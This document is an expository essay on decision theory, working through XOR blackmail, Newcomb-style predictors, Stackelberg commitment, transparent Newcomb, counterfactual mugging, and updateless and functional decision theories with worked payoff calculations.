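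XOR blackmail breaks the separation even though the homeowner has only one decision to make. If she would refuse to pay, cases with a letter contribute 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,000 to her expected payoff, and cases without one contribute nothing. If she would pay, cases with a letter contribute 0.99 × −$1,000 = −$990, but cases without one contribute −$10,000. Paying therefore improves her expected payoff from cases with a letter by $9,010 and worsens it from cases without one by $10,000. If she follows EDT after receiving the letter, she counts the $9,010 gain but not the $10,000 loss, because the loss falls on cases where no letter comes and she has nothing to decide.

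A predictor can make standard game theory fail without distorting anyone's beliefs. Suppose a consultant forecasts the firm's behaviour and writes a report only if the firm would pay a bonus of 1.0 afterwards. The report is right 80% of the time, as before, so "weak" still means a probability of 6/7 that the rival is weak, whether or not the firm would pay. Once the firm has the report, paying the bonus costs 1.0 and brings in nothing. But a firm that would pay expects 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, while one that wouldn't gets no report and expects 2.0. The earlier argument multiplied by P(*o*) because it was the same for every action, but here the chance of receiving a report depends on what the firm would do with it.

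Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, find the same failure in problems with many successive decisions. They study *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which rewards and the next state can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The standard way to solve sequential problems is Bellman's equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the value of the best action available there, assuming that the agent continues optimally. In their small version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability *p* expects 10*p* when it does so and 10*p* + 5 when it takes both. The policy is worth 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy has *p* = 1 and is worth 10. Under that policy, though, taking both boxes would be worth 15, so Bellman's equation would require a value of 15, which no policy achieves.

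The cancellation under perfect recall doesn't rescue the homeowner. She has forgotten nothing, and since she has not yet acted, the factor for her own moves is 1 at both points where she might be reading the letter. It cancels as it should. But her policy also appears in the factor for everything else, because the letter arrives with probability 1 − *q* if there are termites and *q* if there are none, where *q* is her probability of paying. Those two numbers differ, so they stay in the formula:

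P(termites | letter) = 0.01 × (1 − *q*) / (0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.99 × *q*).

A better memory would not help her, because she already has perfect recall. The assumption that fails is that chance moves have fixed probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein touch on a similar difficulty at the end of their discussion of a driver who can't tell two motorway exits apart. They observe that in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, a state does not depend on the agent's act, whereas the driver's position does.

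Kreps and Wilson's approach to several players can still be applied to one agent, by looking for a policy and beliefs that fit together. The agent holds fixed the beliefs its policy gives rise to, and checks that the policy uses only actions that are best according to those beliefs. A policy that passes this check is *ratifiable*. In XOR blackmail, only refusing is ratifiable, for the reason a follower of CDT gives. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, but that is the worse policy against a reliable predictor.

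Against the scheming rival, none of the firm's four policies without randomisation fits the evidence it produces, and randomising does not help. If the firm enters even slightly more often on "weak" than on "strong", every report is false. If it enters more often on "strong", every report is true. If it enters equally often on both, the reports are right 80% of the time, so it should enter only on "weak". This would not happen with an ordinary rival who couldn't read the policy. That rival could make the report uninformative, the firm would always enter and expect 2.0, and neither would have a reason to change. An ordinary player with several equally good options may choose any of them, including the one that makes beliefs and strategies fit, but the scheming rival's response to each policy is fixed.

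### Treating the policy as a first move

An economist could object that none of this requires new theory, because the agent's policy can be modeled as the first move in the game and the predictor's behavior as a response to it. What the agent sees then depends on its own past action, and ordinary game trees handle past actions easily. Games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds are called Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described them in 1934.

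Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage of leading with this game, where the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader does better with U whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 1. A leader who can commit to D gets 2, because the follower then prefers R. Committing to D with probability 0.51 and U with 0.49 is even better, because the follower still prefers R and the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. D resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since it is the worse choice in each column but part of the better policy.

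This way of drawing the problem ranks policies correctly when there is a single agent and a predictor whose responses are known. Each policy becomes a branch at the root of the tree, and all the later probabilities along each branch are fixed numbers. The agent takes the best branch, which is the ex ante optimal policy. That means always entering against the scheming rival, refusing to pay in XOR blackmail and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The tree may have infinitely many branches, as Conitzer notes for random strategies, which makes it awkward to draw but doesn't make it wrong.

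The difficulty is that the leader must be able to commit. Conitzer sets two conditions for a Stackelberg game: the leader can't go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. Merely announcing D would achieve nothing, because the leader would gain 1 by switching to U afterwards, whatever the follower had done. The follower would foresee this and play L. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) accordingly models commitment as an outside intervention that fixes the leader's policy, leaving the leader with no decision to make.

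In the original problems, the agent still has something to decide. A firm that intends to always enter still has a reason to stay out once it holds a report that reads "strong". If it would stay out, it never had the policy of always entering. Redrawing the game shows which policy the firm would like to have, but not how a firm that cannot bind itself comes to have that policy, or whether it should act on it once the report has arrived.

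Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish two ways to read an information set. It can be a point of decision, where the agent makes up its mind, or a point of execution, where it carries out an earlier decision. With perfect recall and fixed chance probabilities, the choice of reading makes no difference, because the best plan is still best when the time comes to carry it out. They raised the distinction for agents who forget, but it also matters for agents with perfect memories when a predictor is involved. The Stackelberg reply simply assumes that every information set is a point of execution.

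A blog post titled *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* defends the reply and accepts this consequence. According to the post, someone who can commit beforehand should commit to taking one box, and someone already facing the boxes should take both. Economists know the pattern from monetary policy. A central bank wants the public to expect low inflation, but once the public has formed its expectations, the bank is tempted to inflate, and the public foresees that. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977, and the post credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with noticing, in a 1982 paper, that its payoffs are ranked in the same order as Newcomb's.

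The parallel is sound, and it shows that planning and acting can conflict even without a fanciful predictor. But its second answer is the two-boxers' position, which one-boxers reject. They think an agent should take one box even if it has made no commitment and knows that the predictor has already worked out what such an agent will do. Fourny (2014) sees two-boxers as treating the predictor like a rival who moves independently of them, and one-boxers as treating it like a Stackelberg follower. The problem as usually told doesn't specify which it is. Anyone who calls the policy a first move therefore adopts the one-boxers' description and also assumes that the agent can commit, which the problem doesn't mention. Some agents can, such as someone who writes a trading program and can't alter it after others have read it. That person has made a real first move.

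### Predictors that do not best-respond

A Stackelberg follower also has aims of its own and chooses its best response to the leader's strategy, but a predictor need not do either. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that the literature on Newcomb's problem generally takes the predictor's behaviour as given rather than as a strategic choice. The letter-writer in XOR blackmail, for example, follows a policy that is a poor way to make money, because she writes to people with termites who she knows will refuse to pay and doesn't write to people with termites who would have paid.

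Bell and colleagues give a more everyday example. If drivers know that a type of self-driving car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often. Modelling the manufacturer as a Stackelberg leader and the drivers as followers would predict the wrong traffic, because it assumes that the drivers choose best responses. Most people do not reason well about rare and terrible events such as crashes, and they work with a simplified picture of how the car behaves. In a Newcomblike decision process, the environment may respond to the policy in any way. However, this model can be used to advise only one agent, whereas game theory can be used to advise or predict all the players at once.

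One can fit a perfect predictor into the Stackelberg model by inventing payoffs that reward it for being right, which makes its behaviour optimal. This fails for a predictor that is right 75% of the time and forecasts "one box" with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the agent's probability of taking one box. In an ordinary game, the follower's expected payoff from each forecast is linear in *p*. The two lines cross at most once unless they coincide, so a follower that is not always indifferent between the forecasts would be willing to randomise at no more than one value of *p*. This predictor randomises at every value of *p*, so its behaviour can be a best response only if it is always indifferent, in which case any other behaviour would be a best response too.

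The way a predictor breaks ties can determine whether an optimal policy exists. In Conitzer's game, a leader who commits to D with probability exactly 0.5 leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. The usual solution has the follower choose R, which gives the leader 2.5, the most it can get. If a mechanism replaces the follower and plays R only when the probability of D is above 0.5, and L otherwise, the leader gets only 0.5 at a probability of exactly 0.5. It gets 2.49 at 0.51 and 2.499 at 0.501, and for every policy there is a better one, so none is optimal. Bell and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the environment's response to the policy jumps.

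## Are such problems well defined?

*Transparent Newcomb* is Newcomb's problem with two see-through boxes, a small one with the $1,000 and a large one that may hold the million. The agent looks into both before choosing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, credits the case to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Neal stresses that in the original problem the agent needs ample time to think after the predictor has finished, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. With see-through boxes, the agent can know the prediction during that time.

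The agent now has two information sets, one for when the large box is full and one for when it is empty. That gives it four policies that don't randomise, one of which seems to make the problem impossible.

### A policy that makes every forecast false

Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent will take one box. We can test a policy by imagining the box full, then empty, and checking each time whether the agent's action would match the forecast.

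| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Contents that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it sees | Forecast true | Forecast false | Full |
| Take both boxes whatever it sees | Forecast false | Forecast true | Empty |
| Take one box only if the million is there | Forecast true | Forecast true | Either |
| Take one box only if the million is absent | Forecast false | Forecast false | Neither |

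An agent with the last policy takes both boxes when the predictor has forecast one, and one box when the predictor has forecast both. Even a predictor that knew exactly how the agent would respond to anything it might see would have no way to fill the box that made the forecast true. The third policy has the opposite problem, because either way of filling the box would make the forecast true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the agent finds.

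MacDermott and colleagues point out that lowering the predictor's accuracy doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose the large box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. An agent with the last policy takes one box only when the large box is empty, so the large box is full in 0% of those cases, not 99%.

Agents that randomise usually break the stipulation too. Let *r* be the probability that the agent takes one box on seeing the million, *r′* the probability that it does so on seeing an empty box, *x* the probability that the box is full, and α the stipulated accuracy. If *r* and *r′* both lie strictly between 0 and 1, the two accuracy conditions are

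*x* × *r* × (1 − α) = (1 − *x*) × *r′* × α and (1 − *x*) × (1 − *r′*) × (1 − α) = *x* × (1 − *r*) × α.

Multiplying the left sides together and the right sides together makes *x* cancel, which leaves

[*r* / (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*r′* / (1 − *r′*)] = [α / (1 − α)]².

At 99% accuracy the right side is 9,801. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time when it sees the million and 1% of the time when it doesn't satisfies the condition exactly. An agent with 90% and 10% does not, since its ratio is only 81. So stipulating the predictor's accuracy also restricts what the agent can do.

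### Excluding the policy, or changing the forecast

Meacham's remedy is to exclude from the game any agent whose disposition would make correct prediction impossible. For the third policy in the table, where the predictor can choose which forecast comes true, Meacham assumes a stingy predictor who leaves the box empty.

Meacham needs the same ban for a betting case by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox, and before each bet an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. Meacham excludes bettors who would back the Red Sox if told their bet will win and the Yankees if told it will lose. When the Yankees are going to win, which is nine games in ten on average, either announcement to such a bettor would be false. The reverse policy has the same problem when the Red Sox are going to win. The ban therefore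 removes both policies and leaves only those that back the same team whatever the predictor says.

The ban suits Meacham's purpose of comparing EDT with CDT, because followers of both theories take both boxes whatever they see and so are allowed to play. It works less well as a description of a choice. A person can look into the large box and do the opposite of what the predictor expected, but the rules exclude anyone who would. The assumption of a stingy predictor also determines how well the third policy does, since a generous predictor would have given an agent with that policy the million.

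Another repair keeps every policy but changes what the predictor forecasts. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*, and fills the box if the agent would then take one box. MacDermott and colleagues, who adopt this version, trace it to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* and to Yudkowsky and Soares. The letter-writer in XOR blackmail already makes this kind of forecast, about what the homeowner would do on receiving the letter. The predictor could equally well forecast the agent's response to an empty box, but that would be a different problem.

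| Policy | Meacham's rules | Forecast of the response to a full box | Forecast of the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it sees | Full | Full | Full |
| Take both boxes whatever it sees | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Take one box only if the million is there | Empty | Full | Empty |
| Take one box only if the million is absent | Not allowed to play | Empty | Full |

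Each policy now determines what the large box contains under either kind of forecast. If the predictor forecasts the response to a full box, an agent with the last policy finds the large box empty, takes it alone and leaves with nothing. The forecast that it would take both boxes if it saw the million is correct, although that situation never arises. If the predictor forecasts the response to an empty box, the same agent finds the million and takes both boxes.

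Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* mentions further variants, in which the predictor requires the agent to take one box in both cases or averages the two responses. Demski thinks the differences matter little on most theories. But they matter a great deal to an agent that chooses its whole policy, because the last policy in the table is the worst of the four under one forecast and the best under the other.

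*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes a predictor that simulates the agent facing one arrangement of the boxes, and simulates the other only if the agent's choice didn't fit the first. If the agent has the third policy, a predictor that starts with the full box would fill the box, and one that starts with the empty box would leave it empty, as Meacham's does. Neither would find an arrangement that fits the fourth policy.

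When a predictor forecasts how an agent would respond to seeing a full box, outsiders can check only some of its predictions. If the box is full, they can see whether the agent takes one box. If it is empty, the agent may claim that it would have left the $1,000 behind had the million been there, and no observation can show whether the agent or the predictor is right.

### Predicting the decision rule

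MacDermott and colleagues turn the second repair into a general principle using *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a node, with arrows leading into it from its parents, the variables its probabilities depend on. The arrows may not form a loop. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. In a *causal* Bayesian network, every arrow also stands for a causal influence, so the diagram shows what would change if somebody intervened on a variable.

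A *mechanised* causal network has object-level and mechanism-level variables. Object-level variables are the things that happen, such as the forecast, the act and the payoff. Each has one mechanism-level parent, which determines how it responds to its object-level parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. If the agent makes only one decision, this rule is its policy.

For transparent Newcomb, the arrows run as follows.

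1. From the decision rule to the predictor's method of forecasting, and from that method to the forecast, which determines what is in the large box.
2. From the decision rule to the act.
3. From the forecast to the act, because the agent sees the contents before choosing.
4. From the forecast and the act to the payoff.

Removing the third arrow gives the original problem with the closed box.

If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the diagram needs an arrow from the act to the forecast as well as the one from the forecast to the act. Those two arrows form a loop, and there is no longer any place to start multiplying. When the forecast depends on the rule instead, the probability of a complete outcome (leaving out the payoff) is

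P(rule) × P(forecast | rule) × P(act | forecast, rule).

If each of these factors is a valid probability distribution, their product is too. So the predictor can have any level of accuracy about decision rules, and the agent can follow any rule for responding to the boxes, without either restricting the other. Predicting the response to a single observation is a special case, since the decision rule includes that response. For example, if the predictor is 99% accurate about responses to a full box, an agent that takes one box only when the million is absent will find the box empty 99% of the time and full 1% of the time.

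AlephNeil's strategy-dependent node and the "dependants" of Cooper and colleagues both avoid the loop by responding to the agent's policy rather than its act. The entry problem with the scheming rival is also well defined, even though none of the firm's policies fits the evidence it produces.

If the agent randomises, the problem must also specify whether the predictor can foresee the random outcome. Either choice gives a well-defined problem, but the two problems are different. MacDermott and colleagues usually consider agents that don't randomise, and represent one that does as observing a source of randomness before it acts. Suppose an agent that sees the million tosses a fair coin, then takes one box on heads and both on tails. A predictor that knows only this rule might fill the box half the time, and the agent would then take both boxes on half the occasions when it found the million.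 A predictor that also foresees the coin toss would fill the box only when the coin was going to land heads, so the agent would never see the million and take both boxes.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) had already used Bayesian networks to argue that the original, closed-box problem mixes up two games. They imagine two people reasoning about two variables, the forecast *g* and the agent's choice *y*.

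"Fearful" takes the predictor's accuracy as given. The predictor fixes P(*g* | *y*), the chance of each forecast for each choice, and the agent fixes P(*y*), the chance of each choice. If the predictor is accurate enough, the agent should take one box. "Realist" assumes instead that the agent chooses independently of the forecast. The predictor fixes P(*g*), the chance of each forecast, and the agent, who doesn't know the forecast, fixes probabilities for its choices that are the same whatever the forecast was. The agent should then take both boxes.

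Each game has a clear answer, but Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both at once. Suppose the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast. A forecast of "both" is then wrong a quarter of the time and a forecast of "one" is wrong three quarters of the time, which contradicts Fearful's assumption that the predictor is always right. More generally, if the predictor has the same accuracy for both choices and that accuracy is above one half, the only policies that can ignore the forecast are always taking one box and always taking both. Wolpert and Benford therefore consider perfect prediction a distraction, since a mediocre predictor leads to the same conflict. They conclude that Newcomb's question doesn't specify which game the agent is playing, and that specifying it removes the paradox.

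A fuller version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), names two ways players' strategies can fail to combine properly. A game is *over-played* if some combination of strategies fits no probability distribution, and *under-played* if some combination fits more than one.

Both faults appear when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is supposed to forecast the act perfectly. Taking one box only if the million is absent makes the game over-played, and taking one box only if it is present makes it under-played. Realist's game needs only a small amendment. The agent can now see the forecast, so it fixes a separate distribution over choices for each forecast, and the predictor still fixes P(*g*). Fearful's game no longer works, because it has the agent set one probability when an agent that can see into the boxes controls two. The incompatibility that Wolpert and Benford found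 therefore gets worse, since both reasoners had a coherent game with a closed box but only Realist has one with transparent boxes.

Their analysis of the closed box also doesn't depend on timing, so it holds even if the "prediction" comes after the choice. With transparent boxes, the prediction must come first, because the agent sees its result before choosing.

Adding the policy as a third variable removes the need to choose between these two games. Wolpert and Benford arrive at two games because they have two variables, which can be ordered in only two ways. With the policy included, the game has the diagram of MacDermott and colleagues, where the agent fixes the policy and the predictor fixes the chance of each forecast given the policy. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* shows that a game built on a single Bayesian network is never over-played or under-played. One-boxers can restate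 their position in this third game without contradiction. Realist can still object that the forecast is in the past by the time the agent looks into the boxes, so the agent is choosing only an act. But both sides can now argue about what the agent chooses within the same well-defined problem.

### Problems that take a whole decision procedure

Demski reaches a similar view by asking what it means to put an agent into a problem. Philosophers usually describe a problem by giving the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the acts open to it. Demski calls such a description a *decision-point* and thinks it suits people who regard decision theory as the study of good advice. But a decision-point can be consistent and still describe a situation that followers of a given theory could never be in.

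Someone designing an agent needs more than this. Demski defines a *decision procedure* as a function from decision-points to acts, and a *decision problem* as a function from a whole decision procedure to a world, meaning a record of everything that happened. A decision problem may involve chance. It can run the procedure on several decision-points, including some that describe events that never occur, but it has no access to the procedure's source code. Transparent Newcomb can then be described in three steps.

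1. Run the procedure on the decision-point in which the agent sees a full large box.
2. Put the million in the box if the answer is "take one", and leave it empty otherwise.
3. Run the procedure on the decision-point that matches the actual contents, and pay the agent accordingly.

These steps work for every procedure, including the one that takes one box only if the million is absent. To judge a procedure fairly, Demski also wants it to receive accurate beliefs, and proposes two ways to make this requirement precise.

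*Observation calibration* applies to problems in which each run of the procedure comes with one observation and the procedure remembers nothing from earlier runs. It requires the beliefs at each decision-point to equal the true probabilities, given that observation, in the worlds that result from using that procedure. Observations with probability zero are exempt. In transparent Newcomb, a follower of CDT answers "take both" in the first step, so the box stays empty. In the third step it believes the box is empty, which is true. Its belief about a full box in the first step is exempt because it never really observes one, so the problem satisfies the condition.

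*Subjective-state calibration* has no such exemption. It requires every belief state that occurs while the problem runs to be accurate, including those that exist only in the predictor's calculations. A naive version of transparent Newcomb fails because the first step makes the follower of CDT firmly believe in a million dollars that aren't there. Demski repairs this by having the agent believe only that it *seems* to see a full box, and giving it the correct probability that the box is full. The predictor may then imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary. Working out that probability requires a theory of self-locating belief, which Demski counts against the definition. What the predictor imagines can spoil this kind of calibration even if it has no effect on the boxes.

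Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to admit more problems. A technique called superconditioning, which treats arbitrary changes of belief as Bayesian updates in a larger space of possibilities, can recast essentially any problem that passes the second test as one that passes the first. Recasting problems in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors may do, though Demski allows that the two conditions might be equally general.

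### Why Smoking Lesion fails the test

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent would enjoy smoking. Smoking is harmless, but it is more common among people with a lesion (or gene) that causes cancer. Suppose that 10% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of those people smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 18% of people smoke, and half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with only about 1.2% of non-smokers.

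In this problem, CDT recommends smoking whether or not the agent has the lesion, so everyone who follows it smokes, and 10% of these smokers have the lesion. But the agent believes that 50% of smokers have it. A procedure that always abstains leads to a similar mismatch, since 10% of the non-smokers who follow it have the lesion, while the agent believes that 1.2% of non-smokers do. The original statistics could hold only if the lesion influenced who smokes by some route other than the agent's beliefs and preferences, and then the procedure would no longer be making the choice. Transparent Newcomb avoids this difficulty because the function works out the contents of the box from the procedure it receives.

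EDT can't evaluate an act that has probability zero, and calibrated beliefs give probability zero to any act the procedure never chooses. One of Demski's remedies is a "trembling hand", which makes the agent occasionally perform each act by accident. If the accidents are independent of the lesion, an abstainer who smokes by accident is no more likely than anyone else to have it. Smoking is then no longer evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends it too.

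Sjölander also evaluates a decision theory by what happens to those who follow it, but does not require their beliefs to be accurate. His model of the smoking lesion has one variable for the agent's decision theory and another for the agent's beliefs about the population, which may be wrong. He scores a theory by what would happen if somebody imposed it on everyone, for example through education. He uses the smoking lesion as his running example because he considers it relatively uncontroversial, whereas Demski set it aside for years because it seemed ill defined.

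The disagreement affects what the example can prove. Demski holds that a problem allows a fair comparison of two procedures only if it is calibrated for both. Demski usually counts miscalibration in a procedure's favour, because the procedure can't be blamed for mistakes in a situation it never faces, but concedes that in some cases miscalibration will reflect badly on the procedure.

David Lewis had argued against this kind of requirement. He granted that an agent with full self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also guide agents who know themselves less well. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in this flaw, and that agents ought to learn about their own behaviour over time. This is a good answer for a designer, but it is less useful to a smoker who has read the statistics, can't tell whether a lesion is influencing her thoughts,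 and still has to decide what to do.

### Observations an agent will never make

Some commenters on Demski's essay thought transparent Newcomb didn't make sense. One found Smoking Lesion better defined, because its correlation is imperfect and a person with the lesion might feel a strong urge to smoke and resist it. This commenter argued that if the predictor is perfect and honest, taking both boxes when the large one is full is impossible and shouldn't be listed as an available act.

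Another reader objected to a version in which the agent sees that the large box is empty and must decide whether to still leave the $1,000. On this view, the question never arises for an agent that would take one box on seeing the million, because that agent never sees an empty box. If it somehow did, it should take the $1,000.

The second reader is right about the money. If the predictor forecasts only how the agent responds to a full box, the agent's response to an empty one doesn't affect the contents, so leaving the $1,000 gains nothing. Demski's remark that an updateless agent would leave the small box even when the large one is empty applies only if the predictor examines the agent's response to an empty box.

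The question may still make sense. A follower of CDT never sees the million because the predictor works out that it would take both boxes if it did, and so leaves the box empty. Removing "take both" from the available acts would remove the fact that this forecast depends on. This reply assumes that the agent has a definite response to a situation it will never meet. A computer program has one, since the predictor can run it on any input, but a person may not.

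The objection also depends on the predictor being perfect. If it predicts responses to a full box with 99% accuracy, agents who would take both boxes find the million there 1% of the time, and agents who would take one box find it missing equally often. Every agent can then see the box either full or empty, so observation calibration applies in every case.

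## Should the agent update on what it sees or choose its whole policy in advance?

Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate about how an agent would respond to seeing the large box full, and fills it if it expects the agent to take only that box. The four policies for transparent Newcomb then have these values.

| Policy | Chance that the large box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
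| One box whatever it sees | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | 1% | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | 1% | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy to choose in advance is to leave the $1,000 when the million is there and take it when the million is missing. This policy beats always taking both boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

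### Why CDT and EDT both take the extra thousand

Suppose the agent can see that the box is full. A follower of CDT reasons that the million is there whatever she does, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A follower of EDT would take one box if it were closed, because her act would be evidence about its contents. When she can already see the contents, her act gives her no further evidence about them, so she takes both boxes too. In the diagrams of MacDermott and colleagues, her act is linked to her payoff through her decision rule and the forecast, but observing the forecast's result blocks that route. Followers of both theories therefore expect $11,000 from the problem as a whole.

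Neither has misread her evidence, since a full box contains a million dollars under any policy. But her policy determines whether she sees a full box 99% or 1% of the time. Full boxes contribute 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to the value of the best policy and 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 to the value of always taking both. An agent that updates compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and ignores the difference in how often each policy leads to a full box. The firm made the same mistake with the consultant who wrote reports only for clients who would pay a bonus.

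Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one of Derek Parfit's problems has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They know beforehand that they won't pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them to die. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the two problems match exactly, because subtracting $1,001,000 from the payoffs of transparent Newcomb gives $0 for a free ride, −$1,000 for a paid ride and −$1,000,000 for death.

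Even so, many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing causes this, since dying in a desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer feels like betrayal. That explanation also helps their opponents, because if people pay out of a sense of debt to the driver, the intuition that the traveller should pay is no reason to leave $1,000 in a box.

### Counterfactual mugging

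*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a harder case. An honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns all this only when Omega arrives, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Nesov rules out other reasons to pay by adding that Omega will never return, and that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other version of the agent collects the prize. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse at this point, although the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have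 seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

The observation here does not depend on policy at all. Tails has a probability of one half whether or not the agent would pay, and the report "tails" means the same thing to everybody. Only the payoff after heads depends on the agent's response to tails:

V(π) = 0.5 × *u*(tails, π(tails)) + 0.5 × *u*(heads, π(tails)).

An agent that has updated on tails considers only the first term. The earlier proof that updating leads to the ex ante optimal policy depends on two assumptions, that the chance of each observation is the same for every policy and that the payoff depends only on the state and the action actually taken. Transparent Newcomb violates the first assumption, and counterfactual mugging violates only the second. So updating can fail to lead to the ex ante optimal policy even when the agent's evidence is independent of its policy.

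The two cases also differ in how many agents gain from their policy. Most agents who would leave the $1,000 behind receive a million dollars. Of 1,000 agents who would pay Omega, about 500 receive $10,000, and the other 500, who are the only ones who face a decision, lose $100.

### Updateless, functional and policy-based theories

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed a way of making decisions without Bayesian updating. The post takes the point of view of a computer program that must return an output for whatever input it receives.

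1. List the ways the world might be, each written as a program that may run the agent's algorithm somewhere inside it, and give each a weight.
2. On receiving an input, work out for each possible output how all those programs would run if the algorithm returned that output for that input.
3. Return the output with the highest weighted utility.

An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance doesn't change the weights it gives to possible cases when it sees evidence. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, the agent runs its algorithm on the input "tails". If the coin lands heads, Omega calculates what that algorithm would return for the same input. Returning "pay" costs the agent $100 in the first case and gains it $10,000 in the second. The agent still gives each case a weight of one half, even though the input shows which one is real.

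An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can still learn from evidence. In Dai's second example, balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability of red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A policy here maps past draws to forecasts, and the one with the best average score always gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, that fraction is 4/9, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. In ordinary problems, an agent following the best policy responds to evidence as an agent that updates would.

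In Dai's first version, the agent picks an output only for the input it has received. This can leave it unable to coordinate its responses to different inputs. Suppose an agent hears either "1" or "2" and earns $10 if its answers to the two would differ. Its best answer to "1" depends on what it would say to "2", and vice versa. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the revised version, called *updateless choice* here. Before looking at any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best one. It then looks up its response in that mapping.

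*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, has the agent treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the displays *subjunctively depend* on that sum, and that an accurate forecast depends in the same way on the agent's decision function. The difference from CDT is visible in what each theory maximises after an observation *x*:

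- CDT: E(payoff | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(payoff | do(output of the decision function for *x* = *a*))

Here "do" marks a supposed intervention on a variable. CDT conditions on *x* as a fact, while FDT uses *x* only to pick out which output to vary. An agent who sees a full box asks what would follow if her function returned "one box" for the input "full box". The predictor's model of her would return the same answer, so the box would very probably be full. Although she can see the money, she also considers what would follow if her function returned "both boxes", in which case the box would very probably be empty.

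A function can't have a different output from the one it has, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal 7337. An FDT agent therefore reasons from a logical impossibility whenever it considers an option it will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, but they have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output. They consider finding one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

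William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that whether two systems run the same algorithm can depend on interpretation. His example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none where ours prints one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on how one reads the sign, and MacAskill thinks no further fact settles the question. A predictor may also succeed without modelling anybody's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could beat chance by knowing only a person's nationality. FDT would seem to treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although a main reason for inventing the theory was to recommend taking one.

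Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeps the idea of choosing a policy but drops the impossible suppositions. In *policy-based CDT*, the agent's model contains only physical events and their causes. The policy is one of these events and affects both the forecast and the act. The agent works out what would follow from intervening on the policy instead of the act. Barnett answers the objection that agents can choose acts but not policies by arguing that a policy is just a collection of responses, so an agent who is free to choose each response is free to choose the policy.

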